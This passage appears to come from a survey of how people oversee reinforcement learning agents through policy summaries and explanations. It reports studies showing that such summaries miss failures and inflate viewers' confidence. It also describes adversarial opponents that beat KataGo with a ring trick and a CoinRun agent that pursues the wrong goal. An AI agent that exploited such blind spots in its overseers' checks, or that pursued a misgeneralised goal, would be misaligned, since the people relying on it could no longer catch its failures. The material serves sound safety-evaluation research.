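People who watched clips did worst when an agent's priorities were close together. One highway agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. When asked about this agent, 26% of people who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips answered correctly, as did 18% of those who watched clips of frequently visited states. With three possible answers, guessing would give 33%. The bars raised accuracy to 55% with HIGHLIGHTS states and 44% with frequently visited states.

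### Confidence without accuracy

In most of these experiments, better judgement didn't come with greater confidence. Amir and Amir's second group chose agents more accurately from HIGHLIGHTS than from random clips but felt no surer of their choices. Amitai and Amir found no significant difference in confidence between people who saw separate summaries, who often chose wrongly, and people who saw DISAGREEMENTS clips. In Septon and colleagues' highway study, the bars improved people's answers but didn't change their confidence.

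Towers and colleagues tested whether people could identify an agent's goal from explanations of its decisions. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different goals: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, and to lose a life as quickly as possible. Each question showed a moment from a game and an explanation of the agent's decision, and asked which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. One hundred people each answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, giving 400 answers per kind. Random guessing would get 25% right.

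| Explanation | Correct | Answers marked "confident" or "very confident" | Correct among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation from its training | 53.0% | 271 | 57% |
| Forecast of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 180 | 37% |
| Sentence describing its next action | 28.7% | 220 | 28% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 188 | 24% |

Across the four kinds, people were confident or very confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers. About 38% of those answers were correct, compared with about 31% of the rest, a difference of some seven percentage points. The difference was slightly larger for the videos. For the sentences describing the next action, confident answers were no more accurate than the rest, and people got only 10 of their 48 "very confident" answers right.

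Accuracy also varied with the goal, which the average doesn't show. With the reward forecasts, about half of the answers were correct for the agent that was trying to lose a life, because it was the only one that forecast negative rewards. For the other three goals, accuracy was close to chance. With the videos, 45 of 100 answers about the agent trying to lose a life were correct, and in another 49 people chose hunting ghosts or surviving as its goal. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe that an agent is doing something sensible. If so, explanations will be least reliable when an agent is not doing something sensible, which is what an inspector most needs to detect.

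Some participants said the survey or the explanations were confusing, and there were no attention checks after the comprehension questions, so clearer instructions might have improved the scores. Confusion wouldn't justify the participants' confidence, though, since confused people have good reason to mark their answers as unsure. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers place misplaced confidence in summaries because they don't know what was left out and so assume they have seen enough.

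### Can explanation make an agent safer?

Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025) argue in *xSRL* that explaining an agent can make it safer, because people who understand its weaknesses can repair them. Their method groups recorded states into clusters and draws these as a graph, with arrows for the agent's actions. It labels each cluster with estimates of the agent's expected future reward and its risk of breaking a safety rule. An earlier method, CAPS, draws the graph without these estimates.

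The xSRL study used agents that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker forced some of their actions. The 270 participants were split into nine groups of 30, one for each combination of three explanations and three safety patches. Each participant was asked what an attacked agent without a patch would do in a high-risk state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely. They answered the same questions about an attacked agent with a patch, and also said which of the two was safer.

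| Explanation | Correct, unpatched agents | Correct, patched agents | Picked the safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates for single states | 48.1% | 68.9% | 70.0% |
| Graph alone (CAPS) | 60.4% | 73.7% | 84.4% |
| Graph with estimates (xSRL) | 60.4% | 77.4% | 81.1% |

These results suggest that a graph helps people more than estimates for isolated states, but they don't show that xSRL is better than the graph alone. The two scores are identical for unpatched agents. For patched agents, the difference is ten more correct answers out of 270, which could easily be chance, and people picked the safer agent slightly more often without the estimates. Participants had also watched videos before answering in which an unpatched agent failed under attack and a patched one succeeded, so they could name the safer agent without inferring anything about behaviour they hadn't seen.

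Shefin and colleagues did make their agents safer. In one version of their method, a program checks the estimated risk of each action the agent chooses and, if the risk exceeds a threshold, substitutes an action from a separate policy trained for safety. This works whether or not anyone looks at the graph. The risk estimates also helped find weak points, since an attack aimed at the high-risk clusters reduced the agent's safety by about 72% when it altered half of the actions there. But no participant in the user study searched for a weakness or repaired one. A direct test of the claim would give developers the same agent and repair tools, with and without the graph, and compare the resulting agents.

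The graphs were also not very accurate, so someone could read one perfectly and still be wrong about what the agent will do. The action predicted by the graph matched the real one 63.4% of the time for the unattacked agent and between 31.7% and 34.3% of the time for the patched agents.

### What the tasks leave untested

People can correctly choose the better of two agents without knowing how well it performs. In Huang and colleagues' driving study, a person who prefers policy A is right, but policy A still crashes about once every 700 timesteps. Similarly, someone can correctly say that an agent is trying to survive without knowing how often it fails.

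Asking people to predict a policy's actions comes closer to supporting a claim about unseen states, because a researcher can ask about situations that weren't in the summary. Huber and colleagues report that people in earlier studies predicted actions better when the summary suited the way they generalised from examples. Gyevnar and Towers recommend this kind of test because the answers are easy to check, though they warn that an agent may take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach its goal. A good score shows that people can extend what they saw to the situations in the test, but not that they would be right about a rare situation the researcher never thought to include. The test in which Huang and colleagues asked people when they would take control has the same limit, because the researchers chose the nine traffic situations themselves.

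None of these experiments asked people to estimate how often a policy fails, or to judge whether it ever fails in a state they hadn't seen. The second question is hard to mark, because researchers would need to certify the policy before they could count "it never fails" as correct.

A researcher could take two policies that act identically in every clip, plant a failure in one of them outside the clips, and show people the same summary for both. Nobody could tell the policies apart, so the researcher would measure how many people admit this and how many call the faulty policy safe, which the planted failure makes a wrong answer. The Pong players whose summary lacked a critical state were in a similar position, although the missing state gave them a clue. They did not report significantly less trust than people who saw the complete set.

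## When would checking the critical states be enough?

Anyone who sees only the clips will miss a failure outside them. There is a good argument that such a failure can't do much harm, provided that the clips cover every critical state. If the choice of action hardly matters in the other states, a mistake there makes little difference.

Huang and colleagues base their method on this argument. In their example, a car on an empty highway can speed up, slow down or turn slightly with no real effect on the trip, but it has to slow down at once if a car in front slams on its brakes. Someone deciding whether to trust the car needs to see how it responds when the car in front brakes, and can skip the empty road. In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) similarly conjecture that only a few decisions in a run achieve more than a simple default action would. They test their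 ranking of decisions by replacing the low-ranked ones with the default and measuring how well the simplified policy performs.

### A bound on the cost of unchecked mistakes

A standard result in reinforcement learning theory makes the argument exact. Let Q\*(s, a) be the optimal Q-value, which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. Let V\*(s) be the largest optimal Q-value in state s. The cost of an action is then

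c(s, a) = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)

This is zero for the best action and at most the gap between the highest and lowest optimal Q-values in that state.

The performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, used to analyse a training algorithm, compares the returns of any two policies. For a policy π and the optimal policy, it gives

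V\*(s₀) − V_π(s₀) = E_π[c(S₀, A₀) + γc(S₁, A₁) + γ²c(S₂, A₂) + …]

The left side is the total loss, which is how far the policy's expected return falls short of the best possible. The right side adds up the losses from the policy's decisions over its own runs, with later losses counting for less.

The proof compares the best return the agent can expect before and after each action. Before A₀, this is V\*(S₀). After A₀, the agent has the reward R₁ and can still expect γV\*(S₁), and the average of that sum is Q\*(S₀, A₀). The action therefore lowers the best expected return by c(S₀, A₀) on average. The same is true at every later step, after discounting. When these drops are added together, every V\* term except the first cancels, because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This leaves V\*(s₀) minus the discounted rewards the policy collects.

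Now suppose someone has checked a set of states and found that the policy takes the best action in all of them, and that every other state has a gap of at most t. Decisions in the checked states cost nothing and all others cost at most t, so

total loss ≤ t + γt + γ²t + … = t / (1 − γ)

Suppose a car earns a reward of 1 per step until it crashes, with γ = 0.99. If it never crashes, its return is 100. With t = 0.1, the total loss is at most 0.1 / 0.01 = 10, a tenth of that return.

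Suppose, however, that the check missed a critical state with a gap of 100, where the wrong action causes an immediate crash, and that one visit in a thousand falls in that state, with later visits discounted as in the return. The discounted steps of an endless run add up to 100, so 0.1 of a step falls in this state, and the wrong action there can add 0.1 × 100 = 10 to the loss. That is as much as the bound allows for all the unimportant states together.

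The proof depends on the gap between the best and worst actions. A small gap between the best action and the average gives a much weaker guarantee when there are many actions. Huang and colleagues divided their car's steering range into 200 actions, so one action could be 20 worse than the best even if the best were only 0.1 better than the average. A small gap between the best and second-best actions guarantees nothing, because a third action could be disastrous.

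### A small loss can still include crashes

Crashes in the overlooked state lower the expected return by 10 if they happen at the start of one run in ten. The loss is the same if they happen in every run but only after 229 steps, because 0.99²²⁹ is about 0.1. At ten decisions per second, a car that always crashes after 23 seconds would lose only a tenth of the possible return.

Crashes can also happen in non-critical states, which nobody needs to check according to the argument. If one action has a one-in-a-thousand risk of crashing and another has none, their optimal Q-values differ by 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, so at t = 0.1 the state isn't critical. A policy that took such a risk at every step would crash about once in 1,000 steps, even if it handled every critical state perfectly. Huang and colleagues' two highway policies didn't crash much more often than that.

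To get a claim about crashes, one can set the reward to −1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The loss is then the policy's probability of crashing minus the lowest probability any policy could achieve. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) states the lemma for runs with a fixed number of steps H, and the same reasoning bounds the loss for those runs by t × H. If runs last 1,000 steps and the policy may add at most one crash per hundred runs, t has to be 0.00001. Someone would therefore need to check every state in which the choice of action can change the probability of a crash by more than one in 100,000.

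The argument can support a claim that the policy never crashes only if t is zero and a crash can be avoided from every starting state. When t is zero, every state in which some action raises the risk at all counts as critical. On a real road that includes nearly every state, so checking the critical states no longer means checking only a few.

### What the proof takes for granted

Even the modest claim about average loss holds only if the Q-values are true and optimal and the check covers every critical state the policy can reach. The environment must also stay the same, and the reward must reflect the harm people want to avoid.

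**True Q-values.** Suppose each of the agent's estimates is within η of the optimal Q-value. The best action may be better than its estimate by η and the worst action worse by η, so the true gap can exceed the estimated gap by up to 2η. The bound becomes (t + 2η) / (1 − γ). With η = 0.5, half of one step's reward, the car's bound rises from 10 to 110, which guarantees nothing because the car can't lose more than 100.

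Very accurate estimates would leave little need to check any states. *Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Jiang and Kakade, 2019) proves a result, credited to Singh and Yee, that an agent loses at most 2η / (1 − γ) if it always takes the action with the highest estimate. With η = 0.05, that is 10, the same bound as before, and it holds without anyone watching a clip. A human check is most useful when the estimates are poor, but the states to check are then chosen using those same poor estimates.

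The proof requires every critical state to be checked, but Huang and colleagues showed viewers only ten of the 1,000 states they had classed as critical. Ten may be enough if the policy acts the same way throughout each of the clusters that the examples came from, but someone would have to establish that. Otherwise 990 critical states, nearly a tenth of the recording, remain unchecked. With γ = 0.99, a gap of 1 in each of them would add about 10 to the bound.

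**All reachable states.** A recording contains only the states that came up during the recorded runs. If a child runs into the road in one run out of 10,000, fifty recorded runs will almost certainly not include it. The policy's behavior in that state has little effect on its average return, because the state is so rare, but hitting the child even once would disprove a claim that the policy never hits anyone.

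**The environment must not change.** The optimal Q-values and the states the policy visits both depend on how the environment responds to the policy's actions. When a car is forty metres behind another, braking a second later may make no difference on a dry road but a large difference on ice. A state that nobody needed to check in summer can therefore become critical in winter.

**The reward would have to reflect the harm.** Suppose a car can pass a cyclist with plenty of room or with almost none, and the reward depends only on progress and collisions. If both actions make the same progress and neither leads to a collision, their Q-values are equal and the state's importance score is zero, however accurate the estimates are. A person shown the state would object to the close pass, but the score would not lead the program to show it.

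### A car that must brake and then steer

The proof also uses the Q-values of a driver who acts optimally after the current action, whereas summary methods usually use the agent's own Q-values. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) notes that deep reinforcement learning usually produces a good but possibly suboptimal policy, along with the Q-values for that policy. These Q-values can hide a serious failure even if they contain no estimation error.

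Suppose an obstacle comes into view ahead of a car. To avoid it, the car must brake on the first step and steer on the second. If it doesn't brake, it is going too fast to turn and crashes whatever it does next. If it brakes but then goes straight, it also crashes. The policy keeps the car at full speed on the first step, and it would go straight on the second even if the car had braked.

Suppose a crash gives a reward of −100 and everything else gives 0, with γ = 0.99. When the obstacle comes into view, the policy's own Q-value for carrying on is −99, because the crash comes one step later. Its Q-value for braking is also −99, because after braking it would go straight into the obstacle, so the gap between the two is zero. A competent driver would steer after braking, so the optimal Q-value for braking is 0 and the gap under optimal Q-values is 99.

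| State | Does the policy reach it? | Gap in its own Q-values | Gap in the optimal Q-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle comes into view | Yes | 0 | 99 |
| Full speed, too late to turn | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Slowed down, obstacle just ahead | No | 100 | 100 |

HIGHLIGHTS, which ranks states by the agent's own Q-values, would give both states on the way to the crash a score of zero. If the recording contains five well-separated states with any gap in Q-values, such as routine lane changes, those fill the summary. The crash then appears only if it falls within a clip chosen for another state. The policy's Q-values do reveal the mistake in the state where the car has slowed down, but that state is never in the recording because the policy never brakes.

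In general, a gap in the policy's own Q-values measures how much one different action would change the outcome if the policy then continued as usual. The gap can be zero in states where avoiding a failure takes two or more changes in a row.

The performance difference lemma can also express the total loss in terms of the policy's own Q-values, but the sum then runs over the states that the optimal policy visits. Here those include the slowed-down state, where the whole loss appears. Kakade and Langford call this difference between the states the policy visits and those the optimal policy visits a "measure mismatch". They give the extreme case of a chain of states where two of the three actions lead away from the goal. With a chain of length 50, an agent that acts at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps on average to reach the goal. No recording of practical length would contain a reward, so Q-values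 learned from it would be zero everywhere and no state would look important.

Some agents try to learn optimal Q-values instead of the Q-values of their own policy. Huang and colleagues' equation for Q-values assumes the agent takes the best available action at the next step, and an exact solution would reflect the obstacle's full importance. But the scores come from a trained network, which only approximates that solution. If the agent has rarely tried steering after braking, it may rate steering no higher than going straight, and that error carries back to its estimate for braking.

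### What a supervisor has to infer

Huang and colleagues address cases like this for policies that run under supervision. They assume the supervisor knows the task and has seen and approved the policy's actions in its critical states. While the policy runs, the supervisor can ignore any state that doesn't seem critical and trust the policy in critical states similar to those already reviewed. If a state seems critical to the supervisor but the policy doesn't treat it as critical, the supervisor should take over immediately. An obstacle in the road would be such a state, so in principle the supervisor would prevent the crash even though the importance scores didn't flag the obstacle.

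This works only if the supervisor, after seeing perhaps ten critical states, knows which other states the policy treats as critical. Huang and colleagues call the burden on the user the primary drawback of their approach. Users need to know the task well, and they can notice that a critical state is missing only if they correctly infer what else would be on the full list. In the brake-and-steer example, the supervisor also has only one step to react.

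Huang and colleagues suggest studying how people generalise from the examples and showing more states to correct their mistakes. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) includes a related method that, like Lage and colleagues' approach, scores a summary by how well an imitation learner can use it to predict the agent's actions in other states. This partly addresses the need to cover all critical states, because a good summary lets the viewer fill in those it leaves out. However, the other states also come from recorded runs, so if the agent never brakes in front of an obstacle in those runs, a summary can get a perfect score without helping anyone predict what the agent would do after braking.

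### Letting something else judge importance

Combining the importance scores of several agents, as Amir and Amir propose, would reduce the reliance on the policy's own Q-values. If two agents would crash into the obstacle either way and a third knows how to avoid it, their gaps are 0, 0 and 99. The average is 33, which may be enough to put the state in the summary. In Amir and Amir's first experiment, people significantly preferred HIGHLIGHTS summaries to the alternatives only for the best agent, which is some indirect evidence that weak agents choose poor clips. One of Amir and Amir's explanations is that the less trained agents had less accurate Q-values, although those agents also had fewer skills to show.

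DISAGREEMENTS goes further by letting a second agent drive for several steps. If that agent avoids a crash by braking and then steering, viewers can see this alongside the first agent's crash. Both methods need at least one agent that can handle the situation. Amitai and Amir stress that each agent's Q-values are only its own estimates, so the second agent's can be wrong too.

Another option is to measure outcomes directly, which avoids errors in the learned Q-values. Pouget and colleagues' ranking doesn't need access to the agent's Q-values, and neither does *Causal policy ranking* (2021), which estimates how much the reward changes when a random action replaces the policy's choice. This doesn't help with the obstacle if the program changes one decision at a time, because the car crashes whether it only brakes or only steers. *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking* (2023) instead groups decisions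 that jointly affect success and ranks the groups. That could reveal that braking and steering matter as a pair, provided the program tries both in the same run.

Shefin and colleagues' program, xSRL, estimates risk separately by training a second network to predict the future penalty for safety violations if the agent takes a given action and then follows its policy. A state is safety-critical if this predicted penalty exceeds a threshold for an action that the policy chooses, whatever the other actions would do. The moment the obstacle comes into view therefore counts as safety-critical because carrying on leads to a crash, even though braking alone would also lead to one.

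This fixes the failure to select doomed states, even though the risk network still evaluates the same flawed policy. It also relaxes the condition on the reward, since the designers can define the cost of a violation separately. If they assign a cost to a close pass, the program can flag the cyclist. But the network needs examples of violations to learn from, and its estimates have to be accurate. The introduction to *xSRL* reports an error below 33.5% for the risk values on the explanation graphs. In the detailed results, only one of the five agents is below that, at 33.2%, and the others range from 43.1% to 62.8%. These errors measure the difference between the graph's values, which average over many states, and the values for the agent's policy.

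### Putting the agent in unfamiliar states

None of these ways of scoring states can select a state that is missing from the recording. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, deal with this by changing the recording itself. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the agent in its training environment and pause at a random moment.
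2. Let a different policy, built to explore, take over for a fixed number of steps and lead the agent somewhere it wouldn't normally go.
3. Give control back to the agent for the rest of the run.
4. Show viewers what the agent does from that point on.

If the exploring policy happens to brake in front of the obstacle and control then returns to the agent, the agent drives into it and the viewer sees the mistake. Frost and colleagues used ordinary actions to reach such states, which guarantees that they are reachable, whereas many randomly chosen states might not be.

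The method therefore addresses the difference between visited and reachable states, and part of the problem of a changed environment. It should help if the agent later starts in a new state that it could have reached in training. Frost and colleagues also expect it to help if the environment changes in only a few places, or in ways that hardly affect how the agent perceives it. They don't expect it to help if the agent starts in a state it couldn't have reached in training, or if the whole environment responds differently, as when a road ices over.

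They tested the method on agents that had to reach a goal in a simple grid of four connected rooms. In the first task, the agent had trained from one room and usually failed when it started in another. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, watched ten clips each, then saw the agent in the unfamiliar room and had to pick its real behaviour from three videos. One false video showed a policy that always succeeded, and the other showed one that failed in a visibly different way. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

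| Clips shown | Correct choice of behaviour | Correct prediction of success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.0% | 63.2% |
| Critical states | 14.6% | 64.1% |
| Unfamiliar states | 36.4% | 69.0% |

People who saw critical states did much worse than chance. Their clips all started from the familiar room and never reached the room in the test, so Frost and colleagues conclude that the clips misled participants. People who saw clips of unfamiliar states did significantly better, but still barely above chance, even though their clips included the room in the test.

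In the second task, 57 people predicted whether an agent would succeed from a given starting point. The groups did not differ significantly. Each agent could succeed from only one of the four rooms, so if the questions covered the rooms equally, someone who always predicted failure would have scored 75%, better than any of the groups.

The conditions for showing unfamiliar states were also unusually favourable. The grid was simple enough for Frost and colleagues to hand-code an exploring policy that could reach every part of it evenly. In a harder environment, that policy would have to learn to explore, and it could miss states too. Frost and colleagues also noticed that many participants brought their own assumptions to the task, such as that an agent that does well in one situation will probably do well everywhere.

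## How much do clean cases say about failures that were not shown?

A few clean cases, meaning runs or clips in which nothing goes wrong, rule out only very high failure rates, and only if they are a random sample. To support a stronger claim, a tester needs either far more runs or a search for failures. If the search finds none, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a failure if one existed.

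### Runs drawn at random

Suppose a policy fails in a fraction p of all runs, and a tester draws n runs independently from the conditions that the claim covers. The probability that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, the tester rejects any value of p that would give a clean record less than a 5% chance. The largest value left solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

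p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For large n the bound is close to 3/n, so a claim of less than one failure in a million runs requires about three million clean runs. At 95% confidence, a tester who always uses this formula will state a bound that is too low at most 5% of the time, but that doesn't make it 95% likely that this policy's failure rate is below its bound.

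Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a company that thinks one accident caused by its self-driving car outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car is worth deploying only if it causes less than one accident per 100 million miles. By the formula above, the company would need about 300 million clean miles to show this with 95% confidence. If it then retrains the policy, those miles are evidence about the old version.

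### Clips chosen for importance

The formula doesn't apply to clips that a program chose by importance score. Suppose the program records 50 drives and shows the five highest-scoring clips, all of them clean. If it always shows a crash when there is one, then all 50 drives were clean and the bound on the crash rate is 5.8%. If its scoring rule never picks out crashes, as can happen with the car that must brake and then steer, five clean clips are compatible with any crash rate, even 100%.

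Most scoring rules will fall in between. If each drive with a crash has probability d of having that crash shown in the summary, the bound is roughly 5.8% divided by d, which is 12% for d = 0.5 and 58% for d = 0.1. The clips themselves give no information about d.

The program already has to go through all the recordings to choose its clips, so with little extra work it could also check every run for failure and report the count. If Septon and colleagues' 2,000 recorded drives for an agent contained no crash, the bound on that agent's crash rate would be 0.15%. Admoni and colleagues' language model described one agent as consistently avoiding obstacles. That agent succeeded in all 500 test episodes, so the bound on its failure rate is 0.6%. The 50 episodes behind the written summary could support a bound of 5.8% at best.

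These figures apply only to the simulator and starting conditions that produced the runs. They also cover only failures that the program can detect, which may include collisions but not close passes.

### Learning where to look

Uesato and colleagues showed how poorly random testing can detect failures, using a simulated humanoid that had to stand without falling. They trained five agents, each for a little under 300,000 episodes. From random starting poses, the median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need about 330,000 such episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more episodes than the agent was trained for.

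Uesato and colleagues instead trained a failure predictor, a network that estimates the probability f(x) that the agent will fail from a starting condition x. The finished agent fails too rarely to provide enough training examples, so they used records from the agent's own training, when it was less skilled and often acted with added random noise. The predictor's inputs include how far training had progressed and how much noise was added, so it can make predictions for the finished agent too.

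To find a fall, the program draws 10,000 starting poses, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this with new poses until the agent falls. In a second test, the agents drove a simulated car, the starting condition was the shape of the track, and a failure was any collision with a wall.

| Median over five agents | Random testing | Guided by the predictor | Reduction |
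|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid: episodes to find a fall | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Driving: episodes to find a collision | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |

The gain in computing time was smaller because the predictor also needs training. With training time included, the search found a fall about 61 times faster than random testing and a collision about 27 times faster.

Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor to compare 50 versions of a humanoid agent saved at different points in training. After 500,000 random episodes in total, 36 versions had no recorded failures, so random testing could not rank them. Using the predictor led to a choice more than three times as reliable. Later versions were not always safer, so the last one was not necessarily the best choice.

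The method relies on earlier versions of the agent failing in ways related to the finished agent's failures. The predictor can greatly overestimate the finished agent's risk of failure, as long as it ranks the starting conditions correctly. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is insufficient if the finished agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. They also tested a simpler search that restarts the agent from every condition that caused a failure in training. For one humanoid agent, this search found no falls, although random testing showed that the agent could fall.

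### From a biased search to a failure rate

A search that concentrates on risky starts finds a much higher share of failures than would occur in normal use. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving less weight to failures from starts that the search tests more often than they normally occur. Uesato and colleagues' version works as follows:

1. Draw a start x in the way that starts normally arise.
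2. Accept it with probability √f(x), and otherwise draw again.
3. Run the agent from x. If it fails, add 1/√f(x) to a running total.
4. After n runs, divide the total by n and multiply by the average of √f over normal starts.

Oversampling starting poses in proportion to the square root of their predicted risk gives the most precise estimate of the failure rate when the predictor is accurate. Suppose one starting pose in 100 is awkward and has a 4% risk of a fall, while the others have a risk of 0.01%. The overall failure rate is about one in 2,000, so 1,000 random runs have a 61% chance of containing no falls. With square-root sampling and an accurate predictor, awkward poses make up about 17% of the tests, and 1,000 tests contain about seven falls. In the estimate, each fall from an awkward pose then gets a twentieth of the weight of a fall from an ordinary one.

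The estimate is correct on average over many series of tests, even if the predictor is inaccurate, provided that f is above zero wherever the agent can fail. But a tester usually runs only one series, and its estimate can be far off. Suppose one pose in 1,000 always leads to a fall, which raises the true rate to about one in 670, but the predictor gives those poses a fall risk of one in 100 million. A series of 1,000 tests will miss all such poses more than 99% of the time, and the estimate will stay near one in 2,000. In the rare series that includes such a pose, the estimate jumps to about 12%.

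In practice, the method needed 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000 to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, which is 34 times fewer. For driving it needed 750 instead of 11,000, about 14 times fewer. These reductions are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because an estimate of the rate has to cover every kind of failure. Uesato and colleagues argue that the estimates would have been far less stable if the predictor had largely missed some kind of failure. They could check the estimates only because they had also run 20 million random humanoid episodes and five million driving episodes. Anyone who needs the method because random testing would take too many episodes can't check it that way.

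### Opponents trained to beat Go programs

Uesato and colleagues searched only among starting conditions that arise in normal use. In a game, a tester can also change the opponent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), where they tested KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo plays far better than any human when it searches ahead through enough possible moves.

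Researchers trained an opponent purely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network but could not see the numbers inside it. The opponent won more than 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, enough to play well above the level of the best humans. Even with ten million steps per move, which can take over an hour, KataGo lost 36 of 50 games.

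The opponent is not good at Go, and amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. An importance score based on those estimates might therefore rate the decisive mistakes as unimportant.

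The opponent's win rate shows that KataGo doesn't beat every weak player, but it doesn't measure how often such rings arise in games between ordinary players.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original opponent then lost all 50 games against a new version that used only 32 steps of search. By the formula for random runs, its win rate against that version was below 5.8% with 95% confidence. Wang and colleagues then trained their opponent further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network, even though KataGo now used 4,096 steps. The 5.8% bound was correct, but it applied only to the opponent that had played those 50 games.

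Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was a later KataGo with more training on hand-made ring positions. For the second, they alternated nine times between training KataGo to resist the latest opponent and training an opponent to beat the latest KataGo. For the third, they built a Go program around a vision transformer, which processes the board differently from KataGo's network, in case KataGo's type of network caused the weakness.

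| Defence | Against earlier opponents | Against newly trained opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | Never lost to the original opponent | Lost 56% of games at 65,536 steps of search |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Lost a low single-digit percentage of games | Lost 42% at 65,536 steps, and 81% to another opponent at 512 |
| Vision transformer | Lost 2.5% to the original opponent at 512 steps | Lost 78% at 65,536 steps |

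The defences made attacks harder. The opponent that won 81% of games at 512 steps won only 4% at 4,096. But most of the successful attacks were new versions of the same ring trick, with differences that hardly matter to a human player. Tseng and colleagues also found a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. An opponent trained with 6% of the computing power used to train that version of KataGo exploited this weakness and won 91% of games at 512 steps.

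More recent work has reduced the problem without removing it. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) mixed transformer layers with KataGo's usual layers. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, this cut the probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. That is a substantial improvement against a known attack, but Tseng and colleagues' results show that such a figure can reveal little about how the program would fare against a new one. KataGo's creator, David Wu, says in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* (March 2026) that the program now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. But he calls the underlying issue "still unsolved", because there are too many combinations of surrounding stones to cover with examples.

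### Cheaper and wider searches

Training an opponent takes a lot of computing. The opponent that used the ring trick took more than 2,200 days on a single graphics processor, about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo itself. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs no training. It looks for game settings in which a policy does badly, using a quality-diversity search, which keeps a varied collection of its best finds instead of only the best one. That suits a tester who wants to know how many different weaknesses a policy has, since a search that stops at its first success finds only one.

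In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), a trained adversary interferes directly with the choices of agents playing simplified poker by removing some of their available actions. The adversary was 2.2 times as effective as random removal in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as effective in a version with 5,531 states. If that trend holds in larger games, random disturbances will become an increasingly poor guide to the worst case. Few policies will face such a powerful adversary in normal use, though, so these results don't give a failure rate.

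Such methods extend Uesato and colleagues' work more than they replace it, because they find weaknesses without estimating how often those would matter.

### When every run fits two goals

As random runs without failures accumulate, they lower the upper bound on the failure rate. But some flaws in a policy make no difference under the usual conditions, so no number of runs under those conditions can reveal them.

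In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels and a reward for reaching a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent tended to run past it to the end of the level. It could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, but it used those skills to pursue the wrong goal, a failure called goal misgeneralisation.

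A viewer who watches the agent in the training levels might think that it heads for the coin or that it heads for the right-hand end. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in every training level, so even a million runs would not change the odds between them. A policy summary made from those runs would show the agent collecting coins, and someone would reasonably conclude that it heads for the coin.

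A stronger search under the same conditions wouldn't help either. Uesato and colleagues restrict their search to the agent's training distribution, where the coin is always at the end of the level. Frost and colleagues' exploring policy could lead the agent to unusual parts of a level, but the coin would still be at the end. Someone has to think of moving the coin, and then a few runs are enough to expose the problem.

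### Explanations that show the worst case

An explanation can be the result of a search for failure. In *Reinforcement Learning Explained via Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières, Cooper and Bannay (2023) explain a policy in a given state by showing the most probable, best and worst scenarios for the next k steps. In the worst scenario, the policy acts as usual while everything outside its control goes as badly as it credibly can.

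An outcome is "credible" only if its probability is at least α times that of the most likely outcome in the same situation. In one test, wind pushes a drone right with probability 0.4, up with 0.3, down with 0.2 and left with 0.1. With α = 0.5, the worst case can include a push down but not a push left, because 0.1 is only a quarter of 0.4. If a push left would drive the drone into a tree, the worst-case scenario won't include that crash. Setting α to 0 allows every possible outcome.

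Finding the true worst case is hard because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. With three outcomes per step, there are 243 sequences of five steps but about 7 × 10²³ sequences of fifty. If the problem has few states, a program can avoid listing every sequence by working backwards from the last step and keeping only the worst result for each state. This method fails when the number of states is also enormous.

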